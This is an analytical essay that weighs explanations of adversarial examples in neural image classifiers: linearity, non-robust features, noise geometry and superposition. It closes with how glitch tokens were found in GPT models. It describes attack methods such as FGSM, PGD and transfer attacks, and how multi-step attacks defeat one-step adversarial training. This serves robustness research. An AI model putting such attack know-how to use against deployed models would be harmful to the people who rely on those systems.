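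Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. They trained one SVM to tell 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. They added a little noise to every pixel in both sets. Each SVM got 2.7% of ordinary digits wrong. They then moved the digits along the weight vector until 99% were mislabeled. This took a change of overall length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155. With 51 times as many pixels, the necessary change per pixel therefore fell by about 6%. It would have fallen to one fifty-first if the ordinary scores had stayed the same size.

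One defense of the 2014 argument is that enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding information. The new pixels nearly copy their neighbors, so the evidence that distinguishes a 3 from a 7 grows with n, the number of pixels, just as the attacker's effect does. If the weights had little to do with the picture, the terms of the ordinary score would mostly cancel, and the score would grow only with √n while the attacker's effect grew with n. Size therefore helps the attacker only when the classifier's weights line up poorly with the picture. The 2014 derivation correctly shows that the attacker's effect grows with n while the cap on the change to each pixel does not, but it does not compare that effect with the evidence for the correct label, which the attacker has to outweigh.

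### A linear classifier with no adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample, a linear classifier without adversarial examples, using pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 pictures per class separated new pictures perfectly, with weights close to zero on the left and close to one on the right.

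The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to move all 5,000 right-hand pixels halfway from black to white. This turns the right half of the picture gray, and a person would also place that picture between the two classes. Moving the pixels further produces an ordinary member of the other class.

Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency. The 2014 paper also makes the weaker claim that a linear model "can" have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. That claim still holds, but it doesn't predict which classifiers will have them.

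Tanay and Griffin also questioned whether linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. The change that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like fine-grained noise. The change that fools a linear classifier on digits is easy to see, and Tanay and Griffin thought it looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had thought the same pattern unrecognizable. This difference weakens the support that the linearity hypothesis got from softmax regression, because a classifier fooled by a large, meaningful change is poor evidence about one fooled by an invisible change.

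### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two labels lies close to the data. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the pictures vary little and still sort nearly all of them as before, but each picture ends up closer to it.

In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the pictures, so accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changes. But the distance from a typical picture to the boundary, which is proportional to the cosine of the angle, shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

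Their best evidence comes from varying the regularization, the penalty in training that discourages a classifier from fitting every example exactly. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white training pictures with pure noise, so that a classifier could get below 2.5% error only by memorizing. With regularization, the SVM stayed close to its original weights and had only very weak adversarial examples. Without it, the SVM fitted every training picture and its weight vector turned by about 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like changes similar to those that fool GoogLeNet then fooled the SVM.

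This comparison comes close to an intervention that could identify a cause. Both classifiers were linear, had the same number of inputs and were trained on the same images, but one was far more vulnerable, so something other than linearity must account for the difference. On the real digits, weakening the regularization in seven steps increased the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages from 5% to 92% of a right angle, and smaller changes could then fool the classifier.

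Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilting, caused by overfitting. They had no experiments on deep networks to support this, and some of their own results cast doubt on overfitting as the cause. When they rescaled each pixel before training, the SVM's boundary was badly tilted, with its weight vector turned by 95% of a right angle, yet the SVM got only 1.2% of test digits wrong. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why different networks often give an adversarial image the same wrong label.

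### Counting the straight pieces

A more direct test measures how close to linear a network is along the line between an image and its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to measure this exactly for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit changes the slope of the network's output only where the unit's weighted sum crosses zero. If a first-layer unit's sum is −2 at one end of the line and 6 at the other, it crosses zero a quarter of the way along. The method finds all the first-layer crossings, splits the line at them, and repeats the process on each piece for the next layer. This produces a complete list of the pieces on which the network is exactly linear.

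Sotoudeh and Thakur interpreted the linearity hypothesis as assuming that an image and its FGSM version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, but they found many pieces between the two. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, lines toward FGSM images had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit length as lines in random directions, though the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the lines. They concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis's fundamental assumption.

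But the number of pieces does not determine how far a function departs from a straight line. A score that rises over four equal pieces with slopes of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 ends exactly where it would with a constant slope of 1. The 2014 paper described the label scores along the FGSM direction as piecewise linear, so its account allowed for more than one piece. A coordinated change probably moves the weighted sums inside a network further than a random change of the same size does, so the sums cross zero more often. This would help explain the extra pieces in the FGSM direction.

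Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipated part of this reply. They granted that the hypothesis needs only a roughly constant gradient, and compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradient on each piece along the way. The average error was more than 250%. This is much stronger evidence than the number of pieces, and it rules out that the gradient as a whole stays roughly constant.

Even so, an attack depends only on the slope along the line it follows. Suppose the gradient of a 784-pixel digit has entries of equal size. Further along the line, it has changed by a random vector 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. In the FGSM direction, all 784 original entries add up, while the random changes mostly cancel, so the slope along the attack would typically change by 2.5/28, or about 9%. A 250% change in the gradient is therefore compatible with a nearly linear change in the score along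 the attack. Real changes in the gradient need not be random, however, so this calculation doesn't establish that the hypothesis is correct. Testing it would require comparing the actual change in the score with the change calculated from the initial gradient, over many pictures. The 2014 plot of label scores does something like this for one digit.

### Training against the one-step attack

Because FGSM needs only one step, Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to attack a network throughout its training. For each picture x, they minimized the average of two errors:

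½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε × sign(g))

The second term is the network's error on a fresh FGSM version of the picture, made with the current weights. A maxout network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% without this training. When it was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The linearity hypothesis correctly implies random noise should be a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training, since its effects on a weighted sum mostly cancel. One control network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another trained on digits with a random change of up to ε per pixel. FGSM still fooled them 86.2% and 90.4% of the time, respectively.

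These tests could not check another prediction of the hypothesis, that a network resistant to FGSM should also resist multi-step attacks, which take several smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each. If the network's error is nearly linear everywhere within the bound, FGSM already makes close to the worst possible change, so a multi-step attack should do hardly any better.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that multi-step attacks still fool networks trained against one-step attacks, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) recount in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Madry's team got better robustness by training against multi-step attacks.

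The training objective explains how this can happen. A network can reduce its error on FGSM images by becoming less sensitive to small changes, or by bending so that the gradient at the original picture no longer points toward the harmful ones. Both lower the objective's second term, but bending leaves the harmful changes in place, and an attacker who recomputes the gradient can find them. The breakdown can also be sudden, as in catastrophic overfitting, where a network's accuracy on FGSM images stays high during one-step training while its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses. This gap could not occur if the network were nearly linear within the bound.

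The linearity hypothesis concerned ordinary training, and training against FGSM rewards networks on which FGSM fails, so Madry's result does not undermine the explanation of the original adversarial images. But it limits where the explanation applies. Ordinary training may produce near-linearity, and a different training objective can remove it while leaving the network vulnerable.

### Would more nonlinear networks be safer?

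Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between networks linear enough to train easily and networks nonlinear enough to resist attack. Their evidence that nonlinearity helps was the shallow RBF network's low confidence on the digits it got wrong. They hoped better training methods would eventually make such nonlinear networks practical.

Later work has linked robustness to more linear networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ordinary networks with networks trained against multi-step attacks, and with others trained by DiffAI, a method that computes limits on the effect of any change within the bound. Over the same distance, the robust networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces, so robust training had made them more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces cause robustness, robustness causes fewer pieces, or something else causes both. Bubeck and colleagues also cite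 two approaches from 2019 that deliberately aim for linearity, one by penalizing curvature and the other by "local linearization".

The mathematics in the 2014 paper already suggested why a network that is linear near the data might be safe. The attacker's effect, εmn, is small if the average weight magnitude m is small. For a linear classifier with two labels, training on the worst change within the bound amounts to subtracting ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) from the score in favor of the correct label. The classifier can reduce this penalty by using smaller weights while staying linear. The paper also noted that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can be constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels. A function that is constant around a picture is linear there, with a slope of zero. A network is vulnerable when its slope is steep relative to its score,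 so Goodfellow and colleagues were wrong to expect that robustness would require giving up linearity near the data.

### Proofs for random networks

The theoretical support for the hypothesis comes mostly from networks with random weights and no training at all. Bubeck and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that give one of two labels according to whether their output is positive or negative. For a picture with d input values, scaled to have length √d, they proved that three things are very likely:

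- The score is no larger than some constant.
- The gradient is no shorter than some constant.
- The gradient changes little over any distance much smaller than √d.

Together, these imply that one gradient step of constant length changes the label. The step is about 1/√d times the length of the picture. Ignoring constants, that ratio is about 1/28 for a digit and 1/388 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

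The proof also clarifies the dispute about linear pieces. A ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly over very small distances, so the network is not smooth at that scale. Over the larger distance that an attack covers, these changes are small compared with the gradient itself, and the function is close to linear. For ReLU networks, the same argument works with a direction that doesn't depend on the image, which gives a proven case of a universal perturbation. In experiments on networks with enough inputs and hidden units, a single step changed the label of all 10,000 samples.

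Later theorems cover more kinds of network:

| Work | Random networks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues (2021) | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU units | One gradient step changes the label |
| Bartlett and colleagues (2021) | Any fixed number of ReLU layers | One gradient step changes the label |
| Daniely and Mehalel (2026) | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth units | One gradient step changes the label |

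Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, attribute the vulnerability directly to near-linearity. They also show that if the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, and adversarial examples become unlikely. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader range of activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the one-step result to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Their proof doesn't cover ReLU, but they conjecture that a similar one would.

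These results answer Tanay and Griffin's objection about picture size for the case of random weights. Random weights are unrelated to the picture, so the terms of the score mostly cancel and a small coordinated change can reverse it. In the black-and-white problem, the weights matched the difference between the classes, so only a large change could reverse the score. A trained network presumably falls between these two cases.

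Near-linearity is not necessary for adversarial examples either. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that they exist in networks with a random first layer and any later layers, however nonlinear. The proof uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where large regions come close to almost every point. According to Daniely and Mehalel, it doesn't show how to find the adversarial examples, and the changes it guarantees are not the smallest possible.

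### The version that survives

The surviving hypothesis is about a ratio. If f(x) is the score by which a picture gets its label and ∇f(x) is its gradient, the distance to the nearest change of label is roughly

|f(x)| / (length of ∇f(x))

provided that the slope in that direction holds up over that distance. For random networks of fixed depth, researchers have proved that the distance is small and that the slope does hold up. For ordinarily trained networks, the success of FGSM suggests that the slope often holds up well enough for one step to work. Bartlett and colleagues left it open whether training preserves the near-linearity of a random network.

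This version does not explain why training leaves the ratio so much smaller than it could be. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, 2022) describes settings in which training produces a vulnerable two-layer ReLU network, even though a robust network of the same kind would classify all the training data correctly. The proof covers gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, and attributes the vulnerability to gradient flow's known preference for solutions with a large margin relative to the size of the weights. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds that the same preference can lead to networks that do well on new data but are easy to fool. In these settings, the vulnerability depends on which of the possible networks training produces, and the linearity hypothesis does not explain why it produces a vulnerable one.

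## Did rival explanations of adversarial images predict more?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the vulnerability of ordinary networks to their training data. They argued that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that really help to tell one label from another. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network uses these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then alter the invisible patterns without a person noticing any change.

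### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so f tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst perturbation that the bound allows. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

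Suppose furriness averages 0.6 and a faint texture averages 0.3, where positive values favor the correct animal. If a permitted perturbation can shift furriness by 0.1 and the texture by 1, an attacker can only lower furriness to 0.5 but can lower the texture to −0.7, making it evidence for the wrong animal.

To test whether networks use such features, the team gave every CIFAR-10 picture a new label by a fixed rule, so that every cat might be labeled "deer". They then altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it under the new label, though a person would still see a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with the right labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet, and repeated both tests with new labels drawn at random.

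| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal reduced-ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would classify 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network that learned what a person sees in the fixed-rule pictures would do worse, because it would call every cat a deer. The new network must have learned to recognize cats from perturbations added to pictures of other things.

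The fixed-rule result is the better evidence, although its accuracy is lower. With random labels, the visible content starts out unrelated to the label, and Gabriel Goh showed that the perturbations can leak a little visible information about the new label into the pictures. Such a leak can't explain the fixed-rule success, because there the visible content points firmly to the wrong answer.

Most other accounts would not predict this result. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a world in which adversarial examples come only from flaws in the classifier, such as overfitting. There, the attacker changes some quantity that the classifier relies on but that means nothing in natural pictures. A new network trained on the altered pictures would learn to rely on that quantity too, and would fail on normal photographs. The pocket view also implies this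 failure. Linearity is less clear, because an attack on a linear classifier copies the signs of its weights, and those weights do sort normal pictures. A second linear classifier could therefore learn something useful from the perturbations, so a defender of linearity could have derived a similar result.

The experiment does well on the date test, since the outcome was unknown and most people would have expected a different one. The construction test is less clear, because the formal definition doesn't imply the result. Goh pointed out that a feature could meet the definition by combining something robust and useful with something fragile and useless. An attacker would then flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn nothing useful. So the prediction came from a stronger idea than the team's formal definition. The experiment gets the lowest grade on the detail test, because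 the account implied that accuracy would be above chance but gave no figure.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace objected that a new network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. If a mediocre classifier calls green pictures "frog", a second network trained on its mistakes learns that green suggests frogs, which is often right. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network copies useful features from the first, as their account says, and that a network trained on perturbed images could not do the same unless the perturbations contained useful features. I think the reply succeeds, although Wallace's experiments make the original result look less strange.

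Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove non-robust features from the data. They took a network trained against multi-step attacks and recorded its internal response to each training picture. For each one, they then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced the same response. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a network with substantial resistance to attack. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network's responses instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. This is close to a clean intervention because only the data changed, but the team could not edit features directly and had to rely on a robust network to select them.

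### Which networks receive transferred attacks?

On this account, attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. An architecture that learns well from the altered, mislabeled pictures must be good at picking up the features that the original network used, so attacks on the original network should transfer to it more often. The linearity hypothesis gives no reason for some architectures to be easier targets than others, because it explains transfer by saying that the networks all resemble the same linear classifier.

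In a 2019 experiment, researchers trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Those that did better on normal photographs were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Researchers already knew that attacks on one network can fool others, but this ranking was new. However, five architectures is a small sample, and any general similarity to a ResNet-50 could raise both accuracy and the rate at which the attacks succeed.

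*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and predicts from this that adversarial examples made with robust classifiers should transfer better to other networks. Its tests confirmed this, though one might have expected a network that resists attacks to be a poor tool for making them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised image classification, where a network learns from labeled pictures. A pattern that helps there might not help a network that learns from pictures in another way. If so, the patterns depend on the training task as well as the data, and calling them "features of the data" is too broad.

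### Adversarial examples that carry nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The standard attack for comparison was projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the bound. PGD lowers the target network's error on a chosen wrong label. Nakkiran trained ten other networks on the same task and lowered this total instead:

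(the target's error on the wrong label) + (the ten networks' average error on the right label)

The second term steers the search away from attacks that would also fool the other ten. The attacks still fooled the target more than 98% of the time. Nakkiran then tried them on a newly trained network and repeated the experiment with mislabeled pictures. The "shifted label" below is the label a network gives if it has learned the visible content of those pictures.

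| Attack | Transfer to a fresh network | After training on the altered pictures: true label | After training on the altered pictures: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cap on each pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, cap on each pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, cap on overall length | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, cap on overall length | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So at least some adversarial examples are flaws of one particular network. Engstrom and colleagues agreed but said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the new examples fit their account of transfer, since a new network also learns nothing from examples that don't transfer. When they added the new data to their earlier plot of the five architectures, the point fell on the same trend line. I count this as a modest success because, although they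 had not forecast the result in their paper, their explanation of transfer implies it, and another researcher produced the data while arguing against them.

The team's reply also stated that networks trained on the fixed-rule pictures rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible content. In Nakkiran's figures, this holds when PGD's cap is on the perturbation's overall length (33.2% against 27.3%) but not when it is on the change to each pixel (23.7% against 40.4%).

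Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A linear classifier could withstand perturbations of 0.9 per pixel on these pictures, but a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, was fooled by perturbations of 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Similarly, Tanay and Griffin found that a classifier's boundary tilted when they forced it to memorize noise.

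The feature account therefore doesn't fully explain why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the distinction between examples that directly use non-robust features and those that don't, and calls the second group "adversarial bugs". The feature account does better at explaining which adversarial examples transfer.

### From errors under noise to the nearest error

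Neither linearity nor the feature account quantifies how far a picture is from its nearest error. Justin Gilmer and others had used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to prove, for simple artificial data, that a classifier's error rate limits how far most inputs can be from an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this idea to make a prediction about real networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

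Add random noise to a picture, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and suppose that the boundary to the wrong label is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. A noisy picture gets the wrong label when this part exceeds the distance d to the boundary. The error rate under noise, μ, is the chance of that happening, so one can measure μ and solve for d:

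d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23 from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy version lies at distance 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. The network can classify 99% of these noisy pictures correctly and still have an error 24 times closer to the original.

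Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the formula's line, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy pictures. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

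Two individual pictures show how rough the forecast can be. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula would give that distance only if about 38% of the noisy copies had been labeled "indri". For the second picture, a CIFAR-10 network labeled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. The paper reports a forecast of 0.081 and a measured distance of 0.159, but the formula gives about 0.11 for those figures, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Both 0.081 and 0.11 are within a factor of two of the measured distance.

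The formula fails for some networks trained to resist attacks. In the CIFAR-10 network that Madry's team had trained this way, errors were further from the images than the formula predicted. The team's network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise than an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is no longer close to flat.

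For pictures that are already noisy, a theorem removes the need to assume a flat boundary. Whatever shape the region of errors has, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary reaches that maximum, and the networks tested came close to it. So at a fixed error rate under noise, no curved boundary could increase the median distance beyond what a flat one gives. This weakens the hope that more nonlinear networks would be safer.

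The account also implies that training for one kind of robustness should help with the other. Training against attacks did improve accuracy under noise, and training on noise gave some protection against attacks. But training against attacks didn't help with every kind of damage. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the network trained against attacks was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

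The distance forecast easily passes the construction test, because its only inputs, σ and μ, can be measured without an adversarial example. It passes the date test for individual pictures, though Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues had explored the general relationship from 2016 onward. Its success counts heavily against the pockets explanation, because random noise would almost never hit a pocket. In two-dimensional slices through picture space, errors found by noise and errors found by PGD also lay in the same connected region. The formula assumes a flat boundary, so its success is better seen as support for both geometry and linearity than for geometry alone. The forecast gives a distance but no direction, and it predicts one kind of error from another without explaining why networks make mistakes under noise.

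### Features that share directions

A third explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. At each layer, the network represents a picture as a vector, and researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction. A plane has room for two directions at right angles. It can hold three if they are 120 degrees apart, but then increasing one feature by 1 changes the readings of the other two by −0.5. This overlap is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Superposition does little harm if features rarely occur together, as is usually the case in natural pictures.

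If a target feature overlaps with a hundred others, an attacker can change it a lot by nudging each of the others slightly. The linearity hypothesis relies on the same sum of many small effects, but superposition also offers a reason why a network would have so many weights unrelated to the input image.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this with small networks that squeeze artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Their account also implies that robust networks should perform worse, since they must give up some features, but researchers had already seen that loss of accuracy.

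Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. When they repeated the 2022 attack, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Superposition fell when they trained toy networks against attacks. They had not expected vulnerability to dip when features settled into opposite pairs, or robust networks to often be more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. The amount of overlap is therefore not enough to forecast vulnerability, because its arrangement also matters.

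*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that toy networks trained to resist attacks store fewer features, and that the ones they drop are the non-robust features defined by Ilyas and colleagues. In toy networks, the superposition and non-robust-feature explanations may therefore describe the same process.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in real networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. They expected the autoencoders to rebuild activity more accurately when features overlap less. The autoencoders did so on versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that had been trained against stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis claim credit for predicting a surprising result, "even if some alternative explanation can retrospectively be proposed". That claim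 is fair under the date test, but it doesn't help their explanation pass the rivals test, because training against attacks changes a network in many ways, and some of them could make its activity easier to rebuild. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also says that untested confounds limit what this measure can show.

They also expected adversarial images to activate more features than normal ones. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. That is a poor result for an explanation meant to cover both attacks.

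### Does the overlap forecast the attack?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set out to forecast particular perturbations. Their artificial task gives the network several groups of numbers, and the right label is the group with the largest sum. The network is linear and squeezes the input into fewer dimensions than there are labels. To turn label j into label k, the best perturbation is proportional to

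Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that squeezes the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network uses to score the two labels. The forecast pattern matched what PGD found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0.

This match would occur with or without superposition, because in a linear network that expression is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The linearity hypothesis implies the match equally well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

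A better test removes the overlap by giving the network as many dimensions as labels. The network then learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. It was still linear, so linearity can't explain the difference. But the lack of errors could also explain this result. A network with enough dimensions can compute the largest sum exactly, and a classifier that makes no errors has no adversarial examples under any explanation, including Ford's.

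The forecast about transfer is the most informative part. Stevinson and colleagues proved that if one network's directions are a rotation of another's, the same perturbation is best for both. They also reasoned that features which often occur together would push networks toward one arrangement, while independent features would leave each network free to settle on its own. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data:

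| Training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independent features | 5% |
| Features that occur in pairs | 33% |
| Features linked in a ring, so that neighbors often occur together | 98% |

The linearity explanation of transfer can't account for the first row. Those networks were linear and learned the same task from the same kind of data, so they should have resembled one another, yet attacks almost never transferred between them. Here the superposition explanation passes the rivals test as well as the date test, although only in small artificial networks.

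The idea of rotation also helps explain a newer finding in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which starts from two networks that compute the same function with different internal vectors. A perturbation of the input must affect both networks equally, but a perturbation of one network's internal vector will usually have no meaningful effect when applied to the other's. Experiments on image classifiers matched this argument, since noise optimized on the raw picture transferred and noise optimized on internal vectors did not. The argument predicts which kinds of attack transfer without assuming anything about what causes adversarial examples.

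Stevinson and colleagues then made three predictions about vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They predicted that interference between labels could be used to predict the structure of an attack, that this would work better as the last layer got narrower, and that the pattern would recur in networks trained from different starting points. For an attack that turns a truck into a car, they used the last layer's weights to forecast which other scores would change, such as "ship" rising and "horse" falling. They left out the truck and car scores because any successful attack changes those in the expected direction.

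All three predictions held, but the strength of the first depends on an unusual design. When the network represented ten labels in two dimensions, the correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Using only two dimensions also guarantees some agreement, because a successful attack has to push roughly toward the target label, and in a plane that leaves few other ways for the remaining scores to move. The team also got high correlations without a narrow layer by using strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the weakest weight decay they tried, the correlation was 0.14.

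*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat across the CIFAR-10 transformers, which would be unexpected if overlap in the last layer determined how vulnerable they were. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and allow that it may be secondary in many networks.

### What each explanation specifies

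| Explanation | Existence of nearby errors | Distance | Direction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Yes, if the data contain such features | No | No | Ranks architectures; links transfer to what a new network can learn |
| Geometry and noise | Yes, from the error rate under noise | Yes, often closely | No | No |
| Superposition | Yes, in toy networks | No, only that more overlap usually means more vulnerability | Exact in linear toy networks; weak side-effect forecasts in accurate transformers | From 5% to 98% in toy networks, depending on the data |

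Each of the three explanations predicted something that the linearity hypothesis had not. The feature account made the riskiest prediction, since hardly anyone else would have expected a network to learn from those mislabeled pictures. Ford and colleagues came closest to a numerical forecast for networks of realistic size. Superposition is the most detailed explanation, but its best results come from networks small enough for researchers to know every feature in advance. The explanations are compatible, since a network could learn fragile patterns from its data, store them in overlapping directions, and have nearly flat boundaries whose distance can be inferred from the network's errors under noise.

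None of the rival explanations predicted the direction of adversarial perturbations better than the 2014 paper did. An attacker still computes the gradient to find which pixels to change in an ordinary photograph, and by how much.

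## Did the tokenizer explanation of glitch tokens predict new ones?

The first glitch tokens were found by accident. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were building a tool that searches the space of token embeddings for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen word. To learn which tokens lie close together in that space, they used k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around central points. Many of the groups contained related words. But when they looked up the token nearest each group's center to see what the group was about, the same few unrelated strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

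Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens. Finding them did not require an explanation, because the search covered the entire vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* calls 133 of them "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group consists largely of word endings such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". Others knew of at least one case before Rumbelow and Watkins published their first post on 5 February 2023. Three days earlier, the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) suggested getting GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a "fun exercise".

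### Guesses from geometry

The first guess, which was wrong, was that the strange tokens had the smallest norms (vector lengths) and so lay closest to the origin of the embedding space. The second guess was that they lay closest to the centroid, the average position of all the tokens. This was true in GPT2-small and in GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, but in GPT2-xl, a larger version of GPT-2, they lay farthest from it.

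| Model | Distance of the most extreme anomalous tokens from the centroid | Average distance of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | about 1.53 | 3.39 |
| GPT-J | about 0.06 | 1.00 |
| GPT2-xl | about 3.33 | 1.84 |

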